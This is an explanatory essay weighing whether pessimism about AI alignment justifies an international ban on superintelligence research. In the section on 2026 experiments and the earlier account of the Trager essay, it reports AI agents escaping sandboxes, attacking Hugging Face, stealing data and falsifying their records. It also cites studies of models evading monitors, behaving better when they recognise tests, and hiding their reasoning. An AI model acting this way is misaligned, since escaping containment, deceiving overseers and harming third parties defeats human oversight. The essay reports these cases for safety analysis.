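# If AI alignment looks out of reach, is a ban on AI research still worth pursuing?

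## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment pessimism is the view, held by some researchers, that nobody will manage this before companies build AI smarter than humans, and that human extinction is the likely result. One would expect people who hold this view to look hard at ways to stop anyone from building such AI, especially an international ban, but for years many of them dismissed a ban as politically impossible and kept working on alignment. The dispute is over whether someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless can rule out a ban because it looks nearly hopeless too.

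*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the puzzle most plainly. It describes an imaginary person who says that AI safety is the world's biggest problem, that there are several different approaches to it, and that the one they know best is at least 99 percent certain to fail. This person still advises everyone to keep to that approach and ignore the others. The post questioned the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential group of alignment researchers, but did not claim that the caricature was accurate. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described the AI safety community around her in similar terms. People who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a benign, godlike machine, and had given up, still thought it delusional to try to coordinate enough people to stop a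 dangerous one.

Low odds alone cannot explain why someone would work on alignment but not on a ban, because both are unlikely to succeed. A person who gives alignment one chance in a hundred and works on it anyway has accepted that such a chance can be worth devoting a career to. To reject working on a ban, they need to identify a difference between the two projects. Perhaps a ban is far less likely to succeed, or would do less good if it did, or the person is a mathematician who would make a poor lobbyist. The LessWrong post allows that MIRI might be right to stay with alignment because that is what its staff do best. Any of these reasons may be true, but each needs an argument, and calling a ban "politically impossible" does not provide one.

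MIRI's own position in this dispute has changed over time. As MIRI (2024) recounts in a strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2017 it began new, engineering-heavy alignment research, but by the end of 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this push had largely failed. MIRI still had much more hope in an alignment solution than in an international agreement, which it thought obviously difficult. It changed its mind in 2023, partly because it had lost more hope in technical work and partly because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. Since then it has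 put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its policy aim is an international halt.

### Alignment and why its failure might be final

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, describes alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. Values and intent can differ, since a system that does exactly what a criminal wants is aligned with its user's intent but not with anyone else's values. The argument about a ban is mostly about intent, because pessimists fear a system that acts on aims nobody gave it.

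Such aims are possible because developers do not write a modern AI system's goals line by line. They train the system on examples and rewards, then judge from its behavior what it has learned, and they can be wrong. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay in Greek translation on how to slow the AI race, recounts a case from the same year. About 1,200 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of the isolated environments meant to hold them and found one another. They set up a message board, planned an attack on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, and stole private information from it. No human had prompted them to do it. On Trager's account, the agents knew that OpenAI would disapprove and found a way to falsify the records of what they had done.

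OpenAI survived that episode and could investigate it. Engineers make most technologies safe by finding out why something failed and fixing it. This works only if someone is still able to fix it after the failure. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including planning, breaking into computers and persuading people. If a superintelligence's aims conflicted with those of its makers, it could foresee their attempts to switch it off and act first. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, but if it happened, people might not get a second attempt.

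*What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a 2021 LessWrong post that its author no longer endorses, describes a situation in which several groups are trying to build powerful AI, none is far ahead, and once one can deploy it the others soon can too. If even one deploys a misaligned system, the catastrophe is permanent. This makes the problem one for governments, because it would not be enough for every developer but one to be careful. The post uses the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, which means AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work. Older texts often use "AGI" for the systems they warn about, where newer ones use "superintelligence". Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common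 Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Bans, pauses, regulation and restraint

A ban here means a binding prohibition on the research and training that lead to superintelligence. It covers every state whose developers could carry on to superintelligence if the others stopped, which at present means at least the United States and China. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for monitoring and strict enforcement to make a ban binding, and accepts that the signatories may have to use military force against a state determined to press ahead.

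By that standard, each of the bills now before legislatures would supply only part of a ban. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

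That temporary halt is a pause, which is meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A measure can be both a ban and a pause, because "ban" describes how it binds and "pause" describes how it ends. MIRI wants a worldwide, enforceable halt that lasts until human understanding of these systems has drastically changed and people can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless actors. This is a ban and also a pause, though its condition is so demanding that it might last for decades. MIRI's fallback is what it calls an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if governments later decide they must. Building it would not commit anyone to using it.

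Loose use of these words has considerably hindered the debate. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes an organized exchange among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. The closest they came to a shared definition was a government ban on models above some level of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with GPT-4 as a possible line. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps regulated by an agency like the one that approves drugs.

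Regulation lets development continue under conditions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline of such rules on November 30, 2026. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, and government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more advanced successor. The line between regulation and a pause is not sharp, because development stops if the law forbids the next step until a developer proves it safe and no developer can. Grace counts this among the ways of slowing AI, and notes that for some systems the stop could be permanent.

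A single company can also hold itself back. Anthropic announced on the same day that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead", meaning that a developer that is ahead uses some of its lead to work on safety. The developer needs nobody else's consent, but it can do this only while its lead lasts. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. A company could keep waiting after its lead ran out, but its rivals would then build what it had declined to build.

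### No harder than what?

Critics of the pessimists say that a ban may be no harder than the alternative. The alternative could be any of three things.

(a) *Making safety work succeed* means solving the technical problem in time through research meant to make AI systems safe, including alignment research. The comparison is between how hard this is and how hard it is to get a ban.

(b) *Getting every developer in the world to use safe methods.* This assumes the technical problem is solved. Someone must still persuade or compel all developers to apply the solution, including those who think the danger is imaginary and those who would lose time or money by doing so.

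(c) *Prohibiting safety work itself.* This compares a ban on building advanced AI with a ban on trying to make it safe. The comparison has little to do with whether alignment is hopeless, but it matters for drafting, because a law against one kind of research may also cover the other where both use the same methods and models.

The debate is mostly about (a), the comparison with getting safety work to succeed. Grace grants that slowing AI is difficult, but says it is far from obvious that this is much harder than designing acceptably safe versions of machines able to take over the world, and doing so before anyone else designs dangerous ones. Comparison (b) matters because a technical solution that only some developers use may not prevent the catastrophe. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that even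 a joint international project would need a ban everywhere else to give the collaborators enough time.

The critics' claim that a ban is "no harder" than alignment needs a scale, because a scientific problem and a diplomatic one have no common unit of difficulty. The natural scale is the probability that each would succeed, given a serious effort, before somebody builds a superintelligence. For a ban, that probability depends largely on political feasibility, meaning how likely governments are to adopt the ban and keep to it if people make a serious effort to bring it about. On this scale the claim is modest, because it holds even if alignment and a ban each have a 1 percent chance, in which case the ban will almost certainly fail. Whether someone should accept the claim also depends on their estimate for alignment. Somebody who gives alignment a 70 percent chance can consistently call a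 ban much harder.

### Good, achievable, worth the effort

Knowing how hard alignment is would not settle what anyone should do, because people who argue about a ban are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether a ban would be good if it existed, whether anyone could achieve it, or whether pursuing it is the best use of the available effort.

Amodei's essay of November 30 shows how easily these are confused. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states is strongest against a halt that those states do not join, so it depends on what kind of agreement is achievable. The benefits also count against a ban that everybody obeys. His claim that AI can be built safely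 denies alignment pessimism, and he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A pessimist can therefore use only part of his argument.

Westover, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, distinguishes how feasible a strategy is from how effective it would be, meaning how much it would raise the probability of a good future once adopted. He thinks more alignment research is feasible but not effective enough, while a pause would be effective and would soon be feasible. Carlsmith also considers whether restraint is desirable. He finds the case for an idealized form of it quite strong, but thinks the hard questions are about the forms that real governments might adopt, some of which could do more harm than good.

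The best use of effort isn't always the option most likely to succeed, since it depends on how much additional work would change each option's chances. Suppose alignment has a 1 percent chance of success and a ban has half a percent, and a hundred more people would leave the first figure unchanged but raise the second to 1 percent. If the two outcomes are about equally valuable, those hundred people should work for the ban, even though it started out less likely. MIRI reasons in roughly this way, saying that its policy efforts are very unlikely to save humanity but that every other plan it knows of is even less likely to. Lisa Thiergart, then on its staff, dissented in the same document. She supported some policy work in the short term, but thought that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage and should keep a substantial share of its attention.

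### Who takes part

MIRI is now near one end of the debate, and its researchers have proposed a treaty, which the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* sets out. Campaigners such as Andrea Miotti want governments to act at once; Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues against waiting for another warning shot. Many alignment researchers would rather keep technical work at the center. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports a large effort toward restraint and rejects the advice to give up on making AI safe. Other critics oppose pauses outright. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment research may not flourish while work on AI capabilities is on hold. The laboratories' public positions come mainly from their executives. Amodei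 (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for slower progress in capabilities so that work to prevent risks could keep up, which is much less than a halt. Among scholars of governance, Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of development and proposes an international standards body instead. A treaty would need the United States and China above all, and in his account each government appears to believe that it must outrun the other.

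## What alignment pessimism claims, and how long a ban it calls for

People who call alignment hopeless can mean at least four different things:

1. *Impossible in principle.* Nobody could ever align a superintelligence, however long they had.
2. *Not in time.* Somebody could, but not before companies build one.
3. *Not by us.* Somebody could, but not present-day humans working in present-day institutions.
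4. *Too uncertain.* Alignment may well succeed, but the chance of failure is too high to accept.

Governments negotiating a ban would want to know when it could end, and the answer depends on which of these claims is true. The ban must be permanent if nobody can ever align a superintelligence, but if researchers are merely unsure, a few years of work might settle the matter. Negotiators who are told only that alignment is doomed can't tell how long the ban should last, which is one of the most important terms of the treaty.

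### Impossible in principle

Computer scientists usually check whether a problem is known to be unsolvable before they invest in it. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complains that nobody has done this for controlling highly capable machines, although researchers publish hundreds of papers and books a year that assume a solution exists. He concludes from a long survey of results and opinions that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He thinks they can make it safer, but that this is not enough when a failure could end humanity.

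The mathematical core of such claims is an old result about computer programs, which *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024) applies to AI. Suppose a program, the checker, could read the code of any AI model and correctly report whether all the model's outputs would be acceptable. An adversary could then write a model that runs a copy of the checker on the model's own code. If the checker reports that the model is aligned, the model gives an unacceptable output, and if it reports the opposite, the model gives only acceptable ones. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can be right about every model.

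The theorem rules out a test for alignment that works on every possible program. As Melo and colleagues point out, engineers don't need such a test, because they can choose which program to build. They can start from simple components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which yields an unlimited supply of systems that are aligned by design. In the paper's simplest example, a filter checks each output of a model and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. But somebody must define "acceptable". This is easy if the output is a number that should lie between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to do it for a superintelligence's plan for running a country's power grid. So although the theorem does not show that alignment is impossible, this approach does not tell us how to align a very capable system.

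There are many more theorems of this kind. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort them into five groups by mechanism, such as tradeoffs between two desirable properties or problems that would take too much computation. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews newer ones. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. One can also construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Großmann admits that these are worst-case results and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, but he thinks the worst case is still the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee.

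That is fair, but people seldom ask for a guarantee. Patients agree to operations even though nobody can prove that their surgeon will never harm them on purpose. Großmann answers that rare failures add up. If a system misbehaves once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it will misbehave about ten times a day. Whether this matters for a ban depends on how bad each failure is, since people can tolerate ten rude answers a day but not one successful attempt to seize power.

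Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and so would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But alignment does not require this sort of prediction. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can still be very confident that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, people might not know what an aligned superintelligence would do next but still have good reason to expect to like the result.

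Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue from evolution, rather than from logic, that alignment is impossible. Their theory, set out in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, concerns fully self-sufficient AI, meaning machines that make and repair all their own parts. Some variations in the parts or the software will happen to help those parts persist and multiply, and these variations will become more common whether or not anyone intended it. Because machines can operate in conditions that would kill humans, selection would, over a long time, push the Earth toward conditions that suit machines and in which biological life cannot survive. Landry and Ellen think good values would not prevent this, because a controller can track only a small part of the components' effects on the world, while selection acts on all of them. They conclude that the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it.

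No controller can track everything, but it might track enough. The human body doesn't monitor every molecule, yet it usually holds back cells that mutate toward unrestrained growth for decades. An aligned superintelligence would know about the danger and could copy its parts slowly, with many independent checks. Selection might still overcome these controls eventually, but that depends on rates nobody has measured, so the theory looks more like a serious worry than a proof. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarizes the theory without taking a side on whether it is true, and recommends further study. The author reports having become less skeptical of it.

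Yudkowsky is pessimistic, but he is not in this group. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he objects that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample would refute it. He adds that when he has used the word "impossible", he has meant only that he could not see a way. According to a comment on *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, Yampolskiy has said that a proof that alignment is impossible would be highly valuable, and the commenter thought that such a proof would compel more investment in bans. It probably would, because governments could then act without trusting anybody's forecast, but the existing theorems are too weak for this purpose.

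### Possible, but not in the time left

The claim that alignment will come too late compares the speed of alignment research with the speed of AI development, so it could be true even if alignment is only moderately hard. Yudkowsky has proposed calling alignment "difficult" if making a powerful AI safe takes two years longer than building it without safety, or 50 percent longer, whichever is less. A developer that spends two extra years on safety could lose a race to one that doesn't.

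In January 2024, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent extinction. It thought most of the field was either working on questions other than the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. When it polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, supports this pessimism about alignment by pointing to much easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still trick leading models into producing output that developers tried to prevent, and the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only once AI is so capable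 that humanity could not recover from a failure.

More money would speed up alignment research, but less than proportionally. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* guesses that the world spent $100 million on alignment research in 2021, and that progress grows with the square root of spending. Twenty times the money would then make research about 4.5 times as fast, so five years would produce as much progress as 22 years at the 2021 rate. Fitting fifty years of progress into five would take a hundred times the money, or $10 billion a year. These numbers are made up, as the post acknowledges, and the square root may be wrong. But if returns do diminish like this, a pessimist who thinks alignment is many decades away cannot make up the difference with funding and needs more time.

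Others reply that failure so far proves little, because so few people have worked on the core problem. A commenter on the 2021 post says civilization has put far more effort into studying asphalt. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update estimates that only ten to twenty people have formed original lines of attack on the core problem, many of them with similar philosophical assumptions. This commenter compares them to the nineteenth-century physicists who searched for the ether for decades because they assumed that absolute rest existed. Progress looked impossible because the physicists had the wrong concepts.

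How much a failure should lower someone's estimate depends on how likely the work was to succeed. As an illustration, if someone starts with even odds that ordinary research can solve alignment, and thinks the work so far had a 10 percent chance of solving it if so, its failure should lower their estimate only from 50 to 47 percent. If the work had been thorough enough to have an 80 percent chance, the same failure should lower the estimate to 17 percent. The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who infers from the record alone that alignment is hopeless. It gives less support to optimism about timing, because nobody can schedule a conceptual breakthrough, and alignment researchers may have a deadline, which the physicists who looked for the ether did not.

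### Possible, but not for us

Nate Soares and Yudkowsky see a problem beyond the lack of time. According to a footnote in MIRI's update, both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They think it should first enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading (running a copy of a human brain as software), and then leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

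This makes sense if researchers must get alignment right before they can test their solution on the AI it is meant to align. Adding more researchers of the usual kind would not help much if none of them could tell a sound solution from a plausible mistake. Yudkowsky has also doubted that civilization can tell whether alignment work is real or bogus. If he is right, governments might overlook a correct solution or accept a false one. MIRI says in its update that regulators may find it hard to determine when it has become safe to proceed with AI, whereas success at enhancing humans is much easier to recognize and the risks are lower.

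Commenters have questioned both halves of the plan. The one who compared alignment with the ether thinks unenhanced humans might succeed, possibly within ten years. Another asks why nobody has first tried a long training program for alignment researchers, given that students routinely spend five or six years on two degrees. A third estimates that enhancement through embryo selection would take decades to generations, and doubts that gene editing or uploading can work in the next few decades. A fourth answers that scientists already know enough gene variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if this is right, the child would need more than twenty years to grow up and learn the subject, so anyone who relies on this route needs a ban that lasts for decades.

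### Too uncertain to bet on

Someone can favor a ban without believing that alignment is impossible, or even unlikely. Scher and colleagues are pessimists, but they do not try to prove that alignment will fail, because they think a 10 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough for a ban. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths. They point out that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

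Many experts put the risk at this level or above. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. That same year, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, spoke of a 20 percent probability of catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. A commenter under MIRI's update thinks MIRI is probably overconfident that alignment is hard, just as it was once overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly. But the commenter still puts the chance of doom from alignment failure at about one half, and considers this more than enough to justify a pause.

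These figures are opinions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions to check them against. Even a large risk doesn't by itself justify a ban, because a ban removes the risk only while it lasts. If developers resumed work knowing no more than before, the 10 percent risk would remain. So people who are merely uncertain have to say what would be learned or built during the delay, and why that requires a delay. They must also weigh the downsides of a ban more carefully than people who expect certain death without one.

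Still, refuting the theorems and the evolutionary argument would not refute the case for a ban. An opponent would have to show that the risk is far below 10 percent, that a ban would not reduce that risk, or that a ban would do more harm than it prevents.

### What experiments in 2026 add

Recent experiments bear on all four claims, though somewhat indirectly. Großmann's survey collects a number of them. The encouraging ones show that training strongly steers what models do, and that automated monitors catch more suspicious behavior when a human reviews what they flag, though this is hard to do on a large scale.

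Other findings give reason to doubt good results. Großmann cites Kale and colleagues, who found in 2026 that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know they are being observed. Also in 2026, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts about how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model can look safer than it is when it recognizes a test. Shen and colleagues compared single models with organizations of several models, all trained to follow Anthropic's written principles. The organizations did better at reaching business goals but worse on ethics.

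METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Großmann quotes one of the OpenAI agents that took part. The agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue." This counts against the hope that AI will behave well once it is smart enough to understand what its developers want, since these agents did understand. Investigators could at least read the reasoning in plain English, but that may not always be possible, because earlier experiments found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing.

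None of these systems is a superintelligence. Their failures show that present methods are unreliable even on easier cases, which is some evidence about harder ones but cannot show that no better method exists. The successes show that developers can steer systems that people can still inspect and switch off. However, a system that can deceive its testers might pass the same tests, and Großmann cites a proof that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify a system's behavior across an unlimited range of situations. Good results would therefore be more convincing with a theory explaining why the method should keep working as AI becomes more capable. Pessimists should still become somewhat less pessimistic if good results keep coming, since otherwise no experiment could count against their view.

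### How long the ban must hold

If alignment is impossible in principle, the ban has to be permanent. If present-day humans are not up to the task, the ban has to last until enhanced humans have grown up and done the research, which could easily take fifty years. If alignment will merely be late, the ban has to last until it is ready, and Scher and colleagues say "potentially decades". Someone who is just uncertain might be content with five or ten years, if that were enough to find out how hard the problem is.

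Long bans are harder to keep than short ones, because each year brings new governments, new rivalries and new chances to cheat. Suppose a ban has the same 2 percent chance of collapsing every year. The probability that it survives 50 years is then 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The table gives the probability for other cases.

| Length of ban | 1% yearly chance of collapse | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
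| 5 years | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 20 years | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 50 years | 61% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 years | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |

A 50-year ban has a 90 percent chance of surviving only if its yearly chance of collapse is about 0.2 percent or less. A permanent ban is certain to fail eventually if that yearly chance stays constant, however small it is.

Pessimism therefore makes a ban both more desirable and harder to achieve. Which effect is larger depends on how much the ban would reduce the risk and how likely it is to last. A moderate might think that building superintelligence now carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and that a five-year ban would let researchers cut this to 5 percent. A strong pessimist might put the risk at 95 percent and think it would take a fifty-year ban to bring it down to 20. If a ban helps only when it lasts the full term, and has a 2 percent chance of collapsing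 each year, attempting it lowers the moderate's risk by 4.5 percentage points and the pessimist's by 27, even though the pessimist's ban will probably fail. If the yearly chance of collapse is 5 percent, the reductions are about 4 and 6 points. These inputs are invented, but they show that a long ban can be more worth attempting than a short one even when it is much less likely to last.

The yearly chance of collapse would change over time. It might fall as inspectors gained experience and countries got used to the rules. It might also rise, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power, which makes a banned project easier to hide. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. If the chance of collapse began at 1 percent a year and doubled every decade, the ban would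 have a 90 percent chance of surviving its first ten years and less than a 4 percent chance of surviving fifty.

The length of a ban also depends on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both agreed to stop but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, a ban lasting decades would have to cover practically the whole world.

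A treaty could state a condition for ending the ban instead of fixing a date. The public statement of late 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence would lift it only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and with strong public support. People who disagree about how hard alignment is can all sign such a text, because the ban will be short if alignment proves easy. Großmann objects to stopping until alignment is solved, since he thinks it is a continuing task that nobody will ever finish. If he is right, a ban with this condition would be permanent, which many of its supporters never wanted. The ban could also end too early if officials under pressure to resume research declared the problem solved when it was not. A 1 percent chance of this each year would shorten the ban's expected life as much as a 1 percent annual chance that a member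 state withdraws.

Even a ban that collapses early delays superintelligence. A ban with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year lasts 50 years on average. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible could count that as 50 more years of human life. If alignment is possible but would come too late without a ban, researchers might need only 20 of those years to solve it.

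## The argument that pessimism favours a ban

If even a ban that eventually collapses could buy decades, people who expect alignment to fail have good reason to want one. Their critics have built an argument on this, with four premises:

1. Alignment has a very low chance of succeeding before companies build superintelligence.
2. If companies build superintelligence without it, the result is a catastrophe, probably human extinction.
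3. A serious campaign has some chance of winning a ban, and this chance is not clearly lower than the chance that alignment succeeds.
4. People who want humanity to survive should put their effort where it raises the chance of survival most.

Pessimism about alignment therefore cannot be the reason to drop the ban. People may still have other reasons to stay out of politics, such as expecting a campaign to do damage, but the poor prospects of alignment support none of them. If anything, people who already expect to die have less to lose by trying something else.

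The first two premises have to use "alignment" in the same sense. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay on MIRI's website, sets a very low standard for success. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did its job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors. In that sense, the second premise is true almost by definition, because failure means that everybody dies, but the first is hard to establish. If alignment instead means that an AI reliably does what its developers intend, the first premise is easier to believe but the second is harder, because people might survive an AI that is merely unreliable. Anyone who argues that reliable AI is out of reach, and then that everybody dies if alignment in Yudkowsky's sense fails, has not shown that catastrophe is likely.

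### Early versions of the argument

*What would we do if alignment were futile?* asked readers to suppose they had seen satisfactory evidence for Yudkowsky's pessimistic view that AGI was coming soon, alignment research was nowhere close, and the first AGI would therefore be misaligned. Even then, the author argued, people could spend far more on alignment and delay AGI in five ways. They could persuade OpenAI to change course. The US government could tighten export controls, which can cover source code and technical concepts as well as hardware. Leading researchers might refuse to deploy a system they believed would destroy the world. Public opinion could turn against AGI research. The United States could also treat violations of norms for AGI research as it treats nuclear proliferation, with measures ranging from sanctions to war. Only this last suggestion comes close to a ban, and the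 author thought it was unavailable because nobody had explained the danger to the foreign policy community in the terms that community uses.

One commenter took the supposition more literally. If convinced that any AI would destroy the world, the commenter would want governments to dismantle every supercomputer able to train GPT-3, close the major chip factories and confiscate game consoles. But the commenter was sure governments would never coordinate on this, even if godlike aliens threatened them with eternal suffering, and concluded that if alignment was impossible, "we might just be doomed."

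Another commenter thought that if Yudkowsky was right, the most effective thing anyone could do was to show it persuasively, since many alignment researchers were still unconvinced. Such doubt is a greater problem for a ban than for alignment research, because a ban requires governments to share much of the fear behind it, while a researcher can work on alignment even if everyone else thinks the danger is imaginary. The first premise gives a pessimist a reason to want a ban, but it makes a ban more likely only if other people come to believe it too.

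In April 2022, a commenter on LessWrong wrote that Yudkowsky gave alignment a 0 percent chance, whereas policy had a chance of more than 50 percent "if tried seriously," and that people were neglecting a giant opportunity. The commenter's optimism was mostly about large companies. Only they could do serious work on AI capabilities at a profit, there were few of them to inspect, and they had a lot to lose by breaking the law. Many of their researchers were rich and respected and would not want to become criminals either. But the commenter thought that an agreement with China was impossible at the time. A law that binds only Western companies is not a ban in the sense used here, so the estimate of more than 50 percent was for an easier goal.

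Skeptics replied that campaigners had not even managed to stop gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. The commenter answered that to anyone who thinks decades of well-funded work could not solve alignment, "even a really hard policy seems easy by comparison". But even a nearly impossible policy would seem easy next to an impossible task, so we cannot judge from this comparison how likely the policy is to succeed.

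The June 2022 version of the argument appeared in the comments on a LessWrong post that mocked plans to have one powerful AI restrain another, likening them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. A commenter saw two remaining options, creating a monster that people can trust or preventing anyone from creating monsters. People on the forum called the first probably infeasible, then said that nobody could shift the political system enough to achieve the second. This made no sense to the commenter, who argued that anyone who really believed alignment was likely impossible would advocate a moratorium, even if they expected it to fail politically. The discussion also produced a weaker first premise, which requires only that the risk is reasonably high and that the chance of alignment preventing it is not.

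An essay on the history of technological restraint, published on a legal forum, argued that if safe alignment is astronomically unlikely, there is a case for permanently giving up some forms of AI. The more pessimistic people are about alignment, the more they should prefer this. The essay did not claim that alignment was that unlikely or that restraint was already warranted, and it treated the feasibility of restraint as a separate question that needed its own evidence. It is the most defensible of the early versions of the argument because it does not use pessimism about alignment as evidence that restraint is politically feasible.

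### How likely a ban would have to be

None of these writers worked out what chance of success would justify a campaign. Some simple algebra gives an answer that depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that humanity survives if nobody campaigns for a ban, mostly because alignment succeeds.
- *q* is the chance that a campaign wins a ban.
- *r* is the chance that humanity survives given a ban.
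- *d* is the amount by which a failed campaign lowers *p*, for instance by taking people away from alignment research or provoking a backlash.

If the campaign wins, the chance of survival is *r*, and if it loses, the chance is *p* − *d*. The overall chance with a campaign is therefore *qr* + (1 − *q*)(*p* − *d*). As long as a ban would raise the chance of survival at all, this is better than *p* when

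*q* > *d* / (*r* − *p* + *d*).

The numerator is what people lose if the campaign fails, and the denominator is the difference between winning and losing. For some invented inputs, the table gives the lowest chance of a ban at which a campaign is worthwhile.

| Survival without a campaign (*p*) | Survival given a ban (*r*) | Loss if the campaign fails (*d*) | Chance of a ban needed |
|---|---|---|---|
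| 5% | 60% | 1 point | 1.8% |
| 5% | 60% | 5 points | 8.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 1 point | 9.1% |
| 50% | 60% | 5 points | 33% |
| 5% | 8% | 1 point | 25% |

The pessimist in the first row should support a campaign that has about a 2 percent chance of winning, while the moderate in the fourth row should want a 33 percent chance. So even if they agree about the politics, "a ban is very unlikely" could be a good objection from the moderate but a bad one from the pessimist. The difference in *p* explains only part of this gap. The moderate also has more to lose, because a failed campaign can do more damage to a project that was going well.

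A failed campaign cannot push the chance of survival below zero, so *d* cannot exceed *p*, and the chance of a ban needed to justify the campaign is at most *p*/*r*. With *p* at 5 percent and *r* at 60 percent, this limit is 8.3 percent. With *p* at one in a thousand, it is about one in 600. A pessimist who rejects a campaign because it would harm alignment research must believe either that the ban's chances are below this limit or that a ban would do little good.

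A ban would do little good in the last row of the table, where it raises the chance of survival only from 5 to 8 percent. Someone could easily hold this view if they think that alignment is many decades away and that no ban will last that long. A commenter defending MIRI's old strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum made this point, saying that solving alignment seemed much more realistic than delaying AGI by 50 years. The commenter added that a ten-year delay might be easier than alignment, but would solve nothing unless researchers used the time to work out alignment. Pessimism can therefore lower *r* as well as *p*, and if *r* falls to the level of *p*, the campaign isn't worthwhile however likely it is to succeed. The critic answered that even ten years would be very valuable, because by then people might have a detailed plan for alignment or strong evidence that it is impossible. The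 defender said that his ten years in the field had taught him how little intellectual progress a decade can bring.

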